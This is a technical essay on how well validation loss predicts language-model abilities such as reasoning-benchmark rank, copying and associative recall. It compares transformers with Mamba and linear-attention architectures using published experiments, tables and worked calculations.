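Accuracy sometimes follows loss closely. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), average accuracy over five benchmarks followed a single curve in validation loss across all the runs, which varied in model size and in how they stretched a limited supply of data. Averaging helps because irregularities on single tests partly cancel. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data on how task performance scales and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39 percent of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to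 the setup could alter the trend completely.

Some researchers nevertheless read the result as a claim about capabilities. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity, whatever their architecture. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and use it to argue that a design with lower loss in small experiments is better for the purposes developers care about. The assumption is reasonable for commonsense and knowledge questions, but *LLMs on the Line* provides no evidence either way about following an instruction over 60,000 tokens.

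### Ranking reasoning models by loss and by proxies

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict all this. The study tried to predict how 18 models, post-trained for step-by-step reasoning and ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion weights, would rank on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The first predictor it tested was loss on 10 million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of general web text. The Spearman correlation between the ranking by loss and the ranking by benchmark accuracy averaged only 0.36, where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

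They then built alternatives, which they call proxy metrics. Instead of solving a problem, the model under test reads a worked solution by an expert, in this case a strong open model, and the evaluator records how well the model predicts each token. Patel (2026) explains in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be* that a model may give high probability to some of the crucial steps when it sees them in context, even if it can't yet solve the problem.

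Each proxy is a weighted average over the tokens of the solution:

Φ = Σₜ mₜwₜ / Σₜ wₜ

Here mₜ is a score for token t, such as whether the expert's token was the model's top guess, and wₜ is that token's weight. The sign of the score is flipped where necessary so that a higher Φ means a better model. If a model guesses two easy tokens correctly and misses a hard one, equal weights give a Φ of 0.67. Weighting by the model's own uncertainty, say 0.1 for each easy token and 0.6 for the hard one, lowers Φ to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Ten kinds of score and eight kinds of weight give 80 proxies, all from a single pass over the text.

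| Predictor | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on FineWeb | 0.36 |
| rBridge (loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert's probabilities) | 0.33 |
| Best single proxy | 0.54 |
| Combination of three proxies | 0.78 |
| Linear ranker using all 80 proxies | 0.81 |

The comparison between 0.36 and 0.81 is not quite even, because the researchers fitted the ranker to the accuracy of some of the same models on four of the benchmarks before testing it on the other two. Models that do well on one reasoning benchmark tend to do well on others, so the ranker had useful information that loss alone does not contain. The single proxy is a fairer comparison with loss because it needs benchmark scores only for choosing among the 80 proxies. At 0.54, it is better than loss but far from reliable. In most trials, the chosen proxy was the share of tokens for which the model's top guess was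 correct, with common tokens given less weight, which suggests that some of what average loss misses lies in the rarer tokens.

### Why both results can hold

All 18 models are transformers, so differences between softmax attention and fixed-state memory can't explain why loss ranked them badly. But they come from six families with different pretraining data, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that pretraining data determines which curve a model falls on. A model trained on more mathematics and less web text may have a higher loss on FineWeb but solve more competition problems. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that open models with the same validation loss performed differently on various tasks, and it attributes differences between models of equal compute to their training data. The families also use different tokenizers, which makes their losses per token hard to compare.

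The two studies also tested models at different stages of training. *LLMs on the Line* tested models that had only been pretrained, while Patel and colleagues measured loss on finished reasoning models, whose loss on web text is no longer their pretraining loss. They included Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B, which are the same size and come from the same base family but had different post-training. Pretraining loss probably can't distinguish these two any more than it could distinguish Kimi K3 from K3.1 Pro.

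The proxy study also followed one model through pretraining, which removes differences in data, tokenizer and architecture. The researchers fitted a curve from loss to accuracy on ten easier benchmarks, using checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 up to step 80,000, and then predicted the scores at step 1.4 million. The predictions were off by 5.9 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for the proxies. The error was only 0.1 points on ARC-Easy but 13.1 on ARC-Challenge. Part of the error comes from extrapolating so far beyond the data. On HellaSwag, for example, the curve fitted the early checkpoints well, but its prediction for step 1.4 million was about 9 points too high.

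A forecaster comparing a transformer with a Mamba model therefore has good reason to trust loss if the two were pretrained on the same data and the task is a short question, at least for models of the size that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested. Proxies might extend these forecasts to other tasks, because an evaluator can choose a text that requires the behavior of interest, such as a long transcript in which an agent correctly obeys an early instruction. But Patel and colleagues included no state-space models, and they list long-context and agent tasks among those they have not tested.

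## Copying text: Pythia against Mamba

Copying a passage from the prompt is a simple task, but it demands a lot of memory because the model has to reproduce every token. Transformers and Mamba models with similar losses behave differently on it. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a small transformer can copy very long strings and that a fixed-state model cannot reliably copy a random string that exceeds its memory. They then found that pretrained Pythia transformers copied far better than Mamba models that had lower loss. The numbers don't support using the proof to explain this experimental result.

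### How a transformer can copy

In the copying task, a model reads a string and a marker that prompts it to copy, then writes the string out one token at a time. At each step it has to find its place in the original. In Jelassi and colleagues' construction, the model takes the last n tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the original, and writes the token that follows it.

Suppose the string is "c a d b a e" and n is 2. After writing "c a", the model finds "c a" in the original and writes "d". After writing "c a d b a", it finds "b a" and writes "e". With n = 1 the method would fail, because "a" occurs twice and a different letter follows each time.

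A transformer with two layers can do this in three steps:

1. For each position in the original, the first layer builds a key from the n preceding tokens. The value is the token at that position.
2. At the position where the model is writing, the first layer builds a query from the n most recent tokens.
3. The second layer compares the query with every key and returns the value stored under the one that matches.

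The construction finds the first n tokens by counting positions from the markers, because the model has not yet written enough text to search for.

To build the keys, the first layer picks out individual recent tokens using attention heads that attend only to a short window. A head that gives equal weight to the last t tokens returns their average. Multiplying each average by its number of tokens and subtracting one result from another isolates a single token when the windows differ by one. If the last three tokens were the numbers 5, 2 and 7, the average of all three would be 14/3 and the average of the last two would be 4.5. Three times the first average minus twice the second is 14 − 9, or 5, which is the token two steps back. In the second layer, the matching key has a slightly larger dot product with the query than any other key. The layer multiplies all the dot products by a large factor,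 so the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the match.

The method works on any string in which no sequence of n tokens occurs twice. For random strings of length L over an alphabet of D symbols, the chance of a repeat is less than L²/Dⁿ. With 26 letters and a length of 300, this bound is 20 percent for n = 4 and 0.8 percent for n = 5. Increasing n by one divides the bound by 26, so the length a transformer can copy grows exponentially with the number of attention heads.

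### What a fixed-state model cannot copy

The lower bound comes from counting. Once a fixed-state model has read the string and the marker, its state alone determines what it will write, provided it always picks the most likely token. If two strings leave the model in the same state, it writes the same output for both, and at least one copy is wrong. A model with |S| possible states can therefore copy at most |S| of the Dᴸ possible strings, and on random strings its error rate is at least

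1 − |S|/Dᴸ

For example, a model with a two-bit state can be in only four states. There are eight strings of three binary digits, so the model copies at least half of them incorrectly.

A random token from a realistic vocabulary of 32,000 tokens carries about 15 bits (log₂ 32,000). A state of 150,000 bits can therefore hold at most about 10,000 such tokens. Each additional token divides the highest possible success rate by 32,000.

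Ordinary text takes less space to store than random strings because much of it is predictable. A model with a perplexity of 6.2 could in principle encode text at log₂ 6.2, or about 2.6 bits per token, so the same state could hold about 57,000 tokens. The random-string bound is therefore too strict for prose, though any finite state still has some limit.

*State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2024) gives a result more favorable to state-space models. It proves that a state-space layer placed between two feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, can imitate the selection step of attention. If one key matches the query better than all others by a fixed margin, the output comes as close as desired to the value stored under that key. Replacing attention with this combination in the copying construction gives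 a two-layer state-space model that copies random strings with arbitrarily small error. The number of weights it needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the string's length.

This does not refute the counting argument. Jelassi and colleagues allowed any rule for updating and reading the state, including one with feed-forward networks, although Nishikawa and Suzuki describe the bound as a limit on a single state-space layer. The bound does assume a finite number of states. Nishikawa and Suzuki's model uses real numbers of unlimited precision, and a single such number can encode a text of any length. On real hardware, the counting bound would apply to their model too.

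Their proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. It covers state-space layers that apply the same filters to every input, but not Mamba, whose filters vary with the input, or linear attention. The size estimate includes the 42nd power of the logarithm of the length. For 1,000 tokens that factor alone is about 10³⁵, so the theorem guarantees nothing about models of practical size. Much smaller models may still do well. In Nishikawa and Suzuki's own small experiments, two-layer state-space models performed about as well as transformers on copying and associative recall. The proof does weaken the idea that only attention can select tokens by their content, which leaves memory and training as the possible obstacles.

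### Learning to copy from scratch

Jelassi and colleagues next trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million weights only to copy random strings of letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn the task with strings of up to 300 letters, and about 10 times as many with strings of up to 30.

They also trained models on strings of up to 50 letters until every model copied them perfectly, then tested longer strings. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The transformers declined more gradually, at a rate that depended on how they encoded position. A transformer with the short-window heads from the proof stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. Transformers with the widely used rotary encoding did much worse than those with two of the alternatives.

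The best transformer seems to have learned something close to the theoretical method. When the researchers planted a repeated sequence in the test strings, its accuracy held steady for repeats of up to four letters and began to drop at five, as expected of a model that searches for its last five letters.

That method has a weakness that large models appear to share. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to copy strings full of repeats. In one test they repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens up to a length of 1,000 tokens, then altered some tokens at random. The more blocks they left intact, the less often the models copied the string exactly. On strings of two symbols, accuracy often fell well below 50 percent at the longer lengths. These strings fit easily into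 the models' contexts, so having the whole text in the cache does not guarantee accurate copying. Wen and colleagues attribute the errors to the way transformers encode position, which favors matching similar passages over counting to the right place.

Another experiment by Jelassi and colleagues is more relevant to whether a model retains its instructions. A model had to find a short sequence in a string and report what came after it. When the sequence was given after the string, the model had to remember the whole string, and Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the sequence was given first, Mamba generalized perfectly to longer strings and beat two of the transformers, because it could hold the sequence in its state and ignore everything that didn't match. A standing instruction at the start of a context resembles this second version, since what the model has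 to keep comes early. So poor copying is weak evidence that a fixed-state model will forget its instructions.

### The pretrained models

The comparison of pretrained models used Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights and Mamba models of similar sizes, with no further training. In the first test, the prompt contained two copies of a passage of web text, followed by the passage's first word, and the model had to complete the third copy. Even the smallest Pythia did far better than the largest Mamba.

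Shuffling the words of each passage, which makes the passage harder to compress, reduced copying accuracy in both families, but more in Mamba. The largest Mamba copied none of the shuffled 300-token passages correctly. With random letters, the smallest Pythia again copied more accurately than the largest Mamba, and the Pythia with 1.4 billion weights copied the letters correctly almost every time.

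Jelassi and colleagues then tested the models on two tasks closer to ordinary use. In the first, the prompt contained an invented phone book, two worked examples and a request for one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia outperformed the largest Mamba. For the second task, they compared the 2.8-billion-weight versions of Pythia and Mamba on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text. Both did about equally well on short passages, but Mamba's score fell faster as the passages got longer. The SQuAD comparison used only 50 questions for each range of passage lengths.

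The copying and phone-book tests counted an answer as correct only if every token was right, which magnifies small differences in per-token accuracy. A model that gets each token right 99.9 percent of the time will copy 300 tokens without error in 74 percent of attempts, while a model that is right 99 percent of the time will do so in only 5 percent. If those rates were also the probabilities the models gave to the correct tokens, their losses on the copied text would differ by just 0.009 nats per token. A large gap in exact copying can therefore come from a difference too small to notice in average loss.

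### How closely the losses matched

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) measured the perplexity of both families on held-out text from The Pile. All the models had trained on The Pile for 300 billion tokens, with the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. The losses below are the logarithms of the published perplexities.

| Pythia | Perplexity | Loss (nats) | Mamba | Perplexity | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
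| 410M | 9.95 | 2.30 | 370M | 8.28 | 2.11 |
| 1B | 7.82 | 2.06 | 790M | 7.33 | 1.99 |
| 1.4B | 7.51 | 2.02 | 1.4B | 6.80 | 1.92 |
| 2.8B | 6.73 | 1.91 | 2.8B | 6.22 | 1.83 |

Jelassi and colleagues matched the models by size, not loss, and at similar sizes Mamba's loss was 0.06 to 0.18 nats lower. This mismatch makes the result stronger. The smallest Pythia copied better than the largest Mamba even though its loss was 0.47 nats higher, so ranking the two models by loss would have given the wrong order for copying.

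Mamba-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, also in the table, have almost equal loss. They differ by 0.010 nats, about as much as Battalov and colleagues found between random seeds of a much smaller model. The two models also score similarly on the six short benchmarks that Gu and Dao report, averaging 59.7 for Mamba and 59.1 for Pythia and differing by at most 1.8 points on any one benchmark. This agrees with what Mayilvahanan and colleagues found. But even Pythia-410M copied better than Mamba-2.8B, so if larger models in each family copy at least as well as smaller ones, Pythia-2.8B must copy much better than Mamba-1.4B.

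The comparison is imperfect because the Pythia model has twice as many parameters and the two families used different training recipes. Gu and Dao trained Mamba with an improved recipe whose peak learning rate was five times that of GPT-3, while another group trained Pythia with its own settings. Each model was trained only once, so it is unknown how much copying varies between seeds. Later experiments with eight billion parameters used the same data and settings for both architectures, which removes the doubt about recipes. Even without those experiments, the recipe alone is unlikely to explain why a model with a much lower loss was so much worse at copying.

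### Memory limits and training

The counting bound cannot explain why the pretrained Mamba models failed, because the passages were far too short to fill their states. Mamba-2.8B has 64 layers, and each layer's state has 5,120 channels of 16 numbers. That makes 5.2 million numbers, or 84 million bits at 16 bits each. A random sequence of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains about 4,700 bits, roughly 1/18,000 of the state's size. Even if each number could reliably store only one bit, the state could hold more than a thousand such sequences. In the phone-book test, the 70 random ten-digit numbers take about 2,300 bits, plus whatever the names require.

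Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models had enough bits to store the text. They conclude that transformers have a built-in bias that makes copying easier. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't show whether Mamba is limited by what it can store or by what it learns to store.

Memory can limit recall in a small model trained specifically for that task. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) derived how large Mamba's state must be to recall pairs of tokens from the context. The required size grows in proportion to the number of pairs and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and a matching lower bound shows that no fixed-state design can do fundamentally better. In small trained models, recall accuracy rose with state size and closely followed the predicted curve, although the full Mamba layer required a fitted constant.

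Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, tested the training explanation with Jelassi and colleagues' code. They noticed that Mamba layers that failed to copy relied mostly on recent input, so they changed the starting weights to make the state hardly decay at first. In most versions, the new starting weights also made queries resemble the keys they needed to match. The architecture stayed the same, and training could still change the weights without restriction.

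Mamba-2 struggled to learn to copy strings of 1,000 tokens with the usual starting weights, but could learn to copy strings of about 4,000 with the new ones. A model with the new weights and a state dimension of 32 performed about as well as one with the usual weights and a state dimension of 512, so it used its memory about sixteen times as efficiently. Copying ability also grew roughly in line with state size, whereas with the usual weights it had barely grown. This is strong evidence that the earlier models had left most of their capacity unused.

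Ordinary pretraining provides some of the same benefits as the new starting weights. Trockman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba with 130 million weights to copy strings of 50 characters, and it generalized well to longer ones. Some layers of a larger pretrained Mamba already had the slow decay and matching queries and keys that help with copying. In 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto restored accurate copying in a pretrained linear-attention model by fine-tuning it on the task. The pretrained models in the original comparison were not fine-tuned on copying, so their scores measure what they learned to do with a prompt from pretraining alone, which may be much less than their architecture allows.

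Knowing the architecture clearly helps a forecaster rank two existing pretrained models at copying, and the cause of the gap hardly matters. The cause matters a great deal for predicting the next model, because a shortage of memory would persist until developers enlarged the state or added attention layers, while a training problem might disappear after a small change to the starting weights or the data. But even with the new starting weights, Mamba could not copy strings much longer than those it had trained on, which the best of Jelassi and colleagues' transformers did almost perfectly.

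## Recalling names and facts from earlier in the text

Ordinary text often repeats names and facts, though it seldom requires a model to copy a whole passage. If an article introduces Tim Rice and mentions "Tim" again 800 tokens later, a model that can use the earlier mention will predict "Rice" next. Evaluators measure loss on held-out text that includes such repetitions, so researchers can calculate how much poor recall adds to the average loss.

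### The first measurements

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on The Pile. They compared attention with gated convolutions, an older substitute for it. A gated convolution combines earlier tokens using weights that depend on how far back each token is, not on its content, then multiplies the result by a function of the input.

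Recall tokens are used to find predictions that need associative recall. A recall token is the second token of an adjacent pair that has already occurred in the same context, such as "Rice" in a repeated "Tim Rice". The definition excludes pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, because a model could have memorized those. Recall tokens made up 6.4 percent of the text.

| Model | Loss on all tokens (nats) | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
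|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 125M | 2.40 | 0.77 | 2.52 |
| Hyena, 158M | 2.45 | 1.61 | 2.51 |
| RWKV, 169M | 2.45 | 1.74 | 2.51 |
| H3, 168M | 2.49 | 1.91 | 2.53 |

Hyena's deficit of 0.84 nats on recall tokens, which make up 6.4 percent of the total, adds 0.054 nats to its average loss. That accounts for its entire overall deficit of about 0.05 nats, and on the other tokens it did slightly better than attention. On average across the gated convolutions, recall tokens accounted for 82 percent of the gap with attention. Even with 1.4 billion weights, a Hyena model predicted recall tokens worse than an attention model with 70 million, with a perplexity of 3.43 compared with 2.41.

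This was surprising because gated convolutions had solved earlier artificial tests of recall perfectly. Those tests had one question per sequence and fewer than 50 different tokens. Arora and colleagues therefore designed multi-query associative recall (MQAR), which has a large vocabulary and several questions per sequence. After reading "A 6 B 3 C 7", for example, a model has to give 3 when B reappears and 7 when C does. The pairs are random, so the model can only get them from the context.

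In these experiments, the attention models had lower loss and better recall, so ranking the models by loss alone would also have ranked them correctly by recall.

### Lower loss with worse recall

Lindqvist and Orvieto found a case in which loss gives the wrong ranking. They compared softmax attention and four kinds of linear attention using the same transformer-style block. Gated linear attention (GLA) has only a forget gate, and DeltaNet has only the delta rule. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) is like Gated DeltaNet but has a separate forgetting rate for each coordinate of the key. All five models had about 340 million weights, the same training data and a context of 4,096 tokens.

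The researchers then measured the loss on 16 million held-out tokens, using almost the same definition of a recall token. They also tracked the first two mentions of rare tokens, so the last three rows of the table overlap with the others. The linear attention columns give the difference in loss from softmax attention in nats, where a positive number means a worse prediction.

| Tokens | Share of text | Softmax loss | GLA | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
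|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 98.3% | 2.39 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Recall tokens | 1.7% | 0.89 | +0.22 | +0.18 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| Recall tokens, under 512 tokens back | 1.4% | 0.77 | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Recall tokens, 512 or more back | 0.3% | 1.45 | +0.56 | +0.46 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| Rare token, first mention | 0.2% | 5.79 | +0.04 | +0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
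| Rare token, second mention, 512 or more back, after a different token | 0.02% | 5.36 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Rare token, second mention, 512 or more back, after the same token | 0.02% | 2.41 | +0.85 | +0.66 | +0.63 | +0.52 |

KDA predicted ordinary tokens 0.02 nats better than softmax attention and recall tokens 0.12 nats worse. Its average loss was therefore lower by

0.983 × 0.02 − 0.017 × 0.12 ≈ 0.018 nats

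KDA had a slightly lower average loss than softmax attention. But when the earlier mention was at least 512 tokens back, KDA gave the correct token a typical probability of 0.17, compared with 0.23 for softmax attention. These distant cases are so rare that the deficit adds only 0.001 nats to KDA's average loss. If the loss differences for each type of token stayed the same, recall tokens would have to make up about 14 percent of the text before softmax attention had the lower average loss. Using the same tokenizer, Lindqvist and Orvieto found that recall tokens made up 3.8 percent of an uncopyrighted version of The Pile.

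This comparison is nearly loss-matched, since a difference of 0.018 nats could come from the choice of random seed. The training data, tokenizer and surrounding block were the same, though the number of weights varied somewhat because some designs need extra gates. The recall gap is unlikely to be chance, since all four linear-attention models had one. KDA is also not weak on rare words in general, because it predicted their first mentions better than softmax attention did.

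Hybrid models show a milder form of the same pattern. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) reports that a hybrid had lower loss than a matched transformer on most token types, but this advantage nearly disappeared on long repeated sequences.

### A question or an exact cue

At long distance, KDA's deficit depended strongly on whether the preceding token was an exact cue (last two rows of the table). The deficit was 0.52 nats when the same token came before both mentions, as when "Tim Rice" is repeated, and 0.02 nats when the tokens differed, as when "Tim Rice" later becomes "Mr. Rice".

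The cue also changed results on standard benchmarks. Lindqvist and Orvieto used four sets of questions about a passage and two tests of extracting facts from documents. They ran each test with its original prompt and again with an exact cue, the four words just before the answer in the document. One original prompt was "The singer who played the Goblin King Jareth in the film 'Labyrinth' was", and its exact cue was "Goblin King (played by".

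| Test | Prompt | Softmax accuracy | KDA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Original | 29.3% | 30.2% |
| Questions | Exact cue | 68.7% | 52.6% |
| Extraction | Original | 52.1% | 21.0% |
| Extraction | Exact cue | 67.7% | 25.5% |

The two models appear equally good with the original questions. The exact cue helps both, but it helps softmax attention much more. In the extraction tests, KDA was already far behind with the original prompt, which resembles the document's wording. Prompt length probably matters too, since with exact cues KDA trailed by 14 points on TriviaQA (about 350 tokens per prompt on average) and by 30 on Natural Questions (about 1,800).

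A correct answer may also come from what a model learned in pretraining. To separate this from recall of the document, the researchers replaced the answer throughout each document with random words of similar length. In one document, for example, "Syrup Check" replaced "David Bowie" as the actor who played the Goblin King. On 1,190 TriviaQA questions, the softmax attention model gave the substituted answer 16.4 percent of the time with the original question and 73.8 percent with the exact cue. The KDA model did so 14.4 and 60.3 percent of the time. With the original question, both models still gave the real answer about 14 percent of the time, although it no longer appeared in the document.

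An evaluator who tested these models only with ordinary questions would therefore conclude that the architecture made little difference.

### What one layer can hold

As with copying, poor recall could come from too little memory or from training that doesn't teach the model to use it. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured memory capacity by training small single-layer models directly on MQAR and varying the size of the state. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, linear attention recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in its state, so a state of 1,024 numbers held about 32 pairs. Increasing the number of weights from 0.27 million to 4.4 million made little difference when the state stayed the same size.

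Koren and colleagues explain why capacity should grow this way. They found that a small Mamba layer handles recall much like a hash table, a data structure that stores each item under a short code. The layer converts tokens into short vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a query returns the right value plus some noise from every other pair. The right value has to stand out from the largest of about V noisy scores, where V is the size of the vocabulary. For a single question and a large number of pairs F, the chance of success is roughly

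p ≈ Φ(√(S/F) − √(2 ln V))

S is the number of state entries that store the values, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With V = 8,192, the second term is 4.25. At 32 entries per pair, the first term is 5.66, so p is Φ(1.41), or 92 percent. At 16 entries per pair, the first term is 4, and p falls to 40 percent. This agrees well with the ratio that Lindqvist and Orvieto measured in linear attention.

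The formula describes what a layer can do when training succeeds, because Koren and colleagues trained each configuration from several seeds and kept the best result. In Zhang's *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), a gated linear-attention model needed a median state dimension of 32 to recall 16 pairs with at least 90 percent accuracy, but the requirement ranged from 16 to 64 across five seeds.

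Each layer in the 340-million-weight language models has a state of 131,072 numbers, which should hold about 3,600 pairs at the slightly lower capacity that Lindqvist and Orvieto found for a larger vocabulary. When they trained single layers of that size on 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens, DeltaNet recalled 3,442 pairs and plain linear attention recalled 3,018. The language models have 20 such layers and read at most 4,096 tokens, so a lack of memory is unlikely to be why they fail to recall a surname from 600 tokens back.

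### What ordinary pretraining teaches

Copying gave similar results. A single layer trained to copy could reproduce about one token for every 30 numbers in its state. On 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, plain linear attention got 91 percent right, DeltaNet 90 percent, and KDA only 48 percent with a state of the same size. KDA's state was large enough to do better, but during training the layer had learned to erase 44 percent of its key channels so quickly that their contents had a half-life of less than one token.

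Lindqvist and Orvieto then tested the pretrained DeltaNet and softmax language models on copying ordinary text. They used teacher forcing, which means the model always sees the correct preceding tokens, even after a mistake. Under this condition, DeltaNet could guess about half the tokens without having seen the passage before.

| Model | Length of passage | Before copy training | After copy training |
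|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 2,048 tokens | 95.4% | 100% |
| DeltaNet | 2,048 tokens | 56% | – |
| Softmax attention | 4,096 tokens | 33% | 100% |
| DeltaNet | 4,096 tokens | about 50% | 99.8% |

The pretrained DeltaNet predicted a 4,096-token passage almost no better the second time it appeared. Softmax attention also failed at this length, because the passage and its copy together were twice as long as its training context. With 2,048-token passages, the passage and its copy fit in that context, and softmax attention could copy after ordinary pretraining, while DeltaNet mostly could not.

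Fine-tuning on copying raised DeltaNet to nearly perfect accuracy with no change to its architecture or state. The fine-tuned DeltaNet even handled longer passages better than the fine-tuned softmax model, with 62 percent accuracy at 16,384 tokens, while softmax attention fell to 3 percent at 8,192. But the training also reduced DeltaNet's accuracy on unseen text from 49.4 to 22.4 percent, so the result is evidence of what the architecture can do rather than a practical remedy.

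### Convolutions, learning rates and sparse supervision

Other researchers have proposed more specific reasons for poor recall, such as the lack of a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. In an MQAR sequence, the key comes just before its value, so a layer processing the value also needs access to the previous token to store the two together.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested tiny models with and without a convolution, using a state of 1,024 numbers. With 32 pairs to recall, the convolution raised the accuracy of a Gated DeltaNet layer from 52 to 98 percent and that of a Mamba-2 layer from 15 to 59 percent. They argue that researchers had wrongly attributed poor recall in earlier comparisons to the recurrence, when the cause was a missing convolution.

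Studies conflict on whether recall depends on the convolution. Koren and colleagues tested a simplified Mamba layer that failed completely without its convolution. But *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) found that a well-tuned single-layer Mamba scored 98 percent without the convolution and 99 percent with it. When Boesch and Wee tuned the learning rates of their models, Gated DeltaNet reached 87 percent without a convolution, but Mamba-2 stayed at 17 percent. Either way, a missing convolution cannot explain the gap in the language models described above, because all four kinds of linear attention there include one.

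Okpekpe and Orvieto attribute much of the gap to optimization difficulties. In more than 3,000 training runs, attention solved MQAR over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba's accuracy was near zero at most learning rates and nearly perfect in a narrow range that the coarser search by Arora and colleagues could miss. The model's shape also mattered. On a copying task, a Mamba model with 150 million weights scored 16 percent with 24 layers and 100 percent with 12 wider ones.

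This explanation could account for part of the gap in the language models, which all trained with the same peak learning rate, but probably not all of it. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's tests, DeltaNet tolerated different learning rates about as well as attention, yet the DeltaNet language model still had a deficit of 0.46 nats on distant recall tokens.

Training may also give models too little practice at recall over long distances. Boesch and Wee gave small two-layer models four pairs, a stretch of distracting tokens and one question at the end. Every recurrent design stayed at chance, about 2 percent, although some had recalled 32 pairs without distractors. Models with attention answered every question correctly. When Boesch and Wee varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, one of these recurrent designs succeeded from seven of ten random seeds, and its best runs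 reached 100 percent. Asking more questions per sequence without varying the distance worked for only one seed in ten, so varying the distance seems to matter more than the number of questions.

These are toy models, and the most successful ones read text in both directions, unlike ordinary language models. One-directional versions succeeded on five of ten random seeds. Boesch and Wee also report that a similar training schedule worked in converted language models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, but their accuracy fell to chance on tokens outside the range used in the recall training.

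Transformers, like fixed-state models, can have trouble learning recall. In *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), softmax transformers did not learn an artificial recall task within 100,000 steps when trained directly on sequences with four pairs. They needed a curriculum that made the task harder in stages. Still, ordinary text seems to give softmax attention enough practice at recall, but linear attention too little.

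### Training for recall

Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this idea by making recall more important during the last 20 percent of pretraining. They kept the architecture and the number of training tokens and steps the same.

The first method, sentence repetition, copies spans of about 64 tokens to later points in the same context. Repeating about 10 percent of the text raised the share of recall tokens from 1.7 to 2.9 percent. The second method gives more weight to tokens that are easier to predict with a long context. During training, the model predicts each token once with the full context and once with a window of at most 512 tokens. If the full context makes the correct token more than e (about 2.7) times as probable, the token's weight in the loss is multiplied by that ratio, up to a maximum of five. For example, a token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 counts four times as much as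 an ordinary one.

In the table, perplexity is the average over two language-modeling tests, WikiText and LAMBADA, and the exact-cue column averages all six recall benchmarks.

| Model and training | Perplexity | Questions | Extraction | Exact cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, standard | 27.8 | 30.2% | 21.0% | 43.6% |
| KDA, repetition | 28.2 | 30.7% | 31.1% | 58.7% |
| KDA, reweighting | 29.2 | 35.2% | 29.5% | 51.7% |
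| KDA, both | 29.7 | 35.1% | 39.1% | 66.1% |
| Softmax, standard | 30.7 | 29.3% | 52.1% | 68.3% |
| Softmax, both | 32.8 | 36.1% | 65.4% | 81.5% |

Using both methods nearly doubled KDA's accuracy on extraction and raised its perplexity by 1.9. When the researchers used both from the start of training, extraction accuracy reached 48.9 percent, close to that of standard softmax attention, and perplexity rose by about the same amount as before. The researchers ran each setting with only one seed, so small differences between methods mean little.

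The two methods together improved KDA's recall but raised its loss on held-out text by 0.054 nats, to roughly 0.04 above that of standard softmax attention. KDA now predicted distant recall tokens 0.15 nats better than standard softmax attention did. Before the extra training, KDA had the lower loss but the worse long-distance recall, so ranking the two by loss gave the wrong order for long-distance recall both before and after.

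Even the loss on recall tokens is an imperfect predictor of how well a model recalls information in use. In a separate run, the researchers gave recall tokens five times the usual weight, which substantially reduced the loss on those tokens but raised extraction accuracy only from 21.0 to 23.6 percent.

The improvements were also uneven. On tests that hide a fact in a long text, the KDA model with recall training throughout scored 54 percent on average, up from 37. On one of these tests, it scored 99 percent with 2,000 tokens of context, 40 percent with 4,000 and 97 percent with 8,000. On two harder versions, the recurrent models answered almost nothing correctly, while softmax attention scored up to 99 percent on one and 62 percent on the other when given exact cues.

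Measuring how much of the gap comes from the training objective requires comparing KDA with softmax attention that had the same extra training, because softmax attention also improved, by 0.37 nats on distant recall tokens. KDA's deficit fell from 0.33 to 0.22 nats, so the new objective removed about a third of the gap. It removed between 29 and 40 percent of the gap for the other three kinds of linear attention. At distances under 512 tokens, KDA's deficit stayed at about 0.07 nats.

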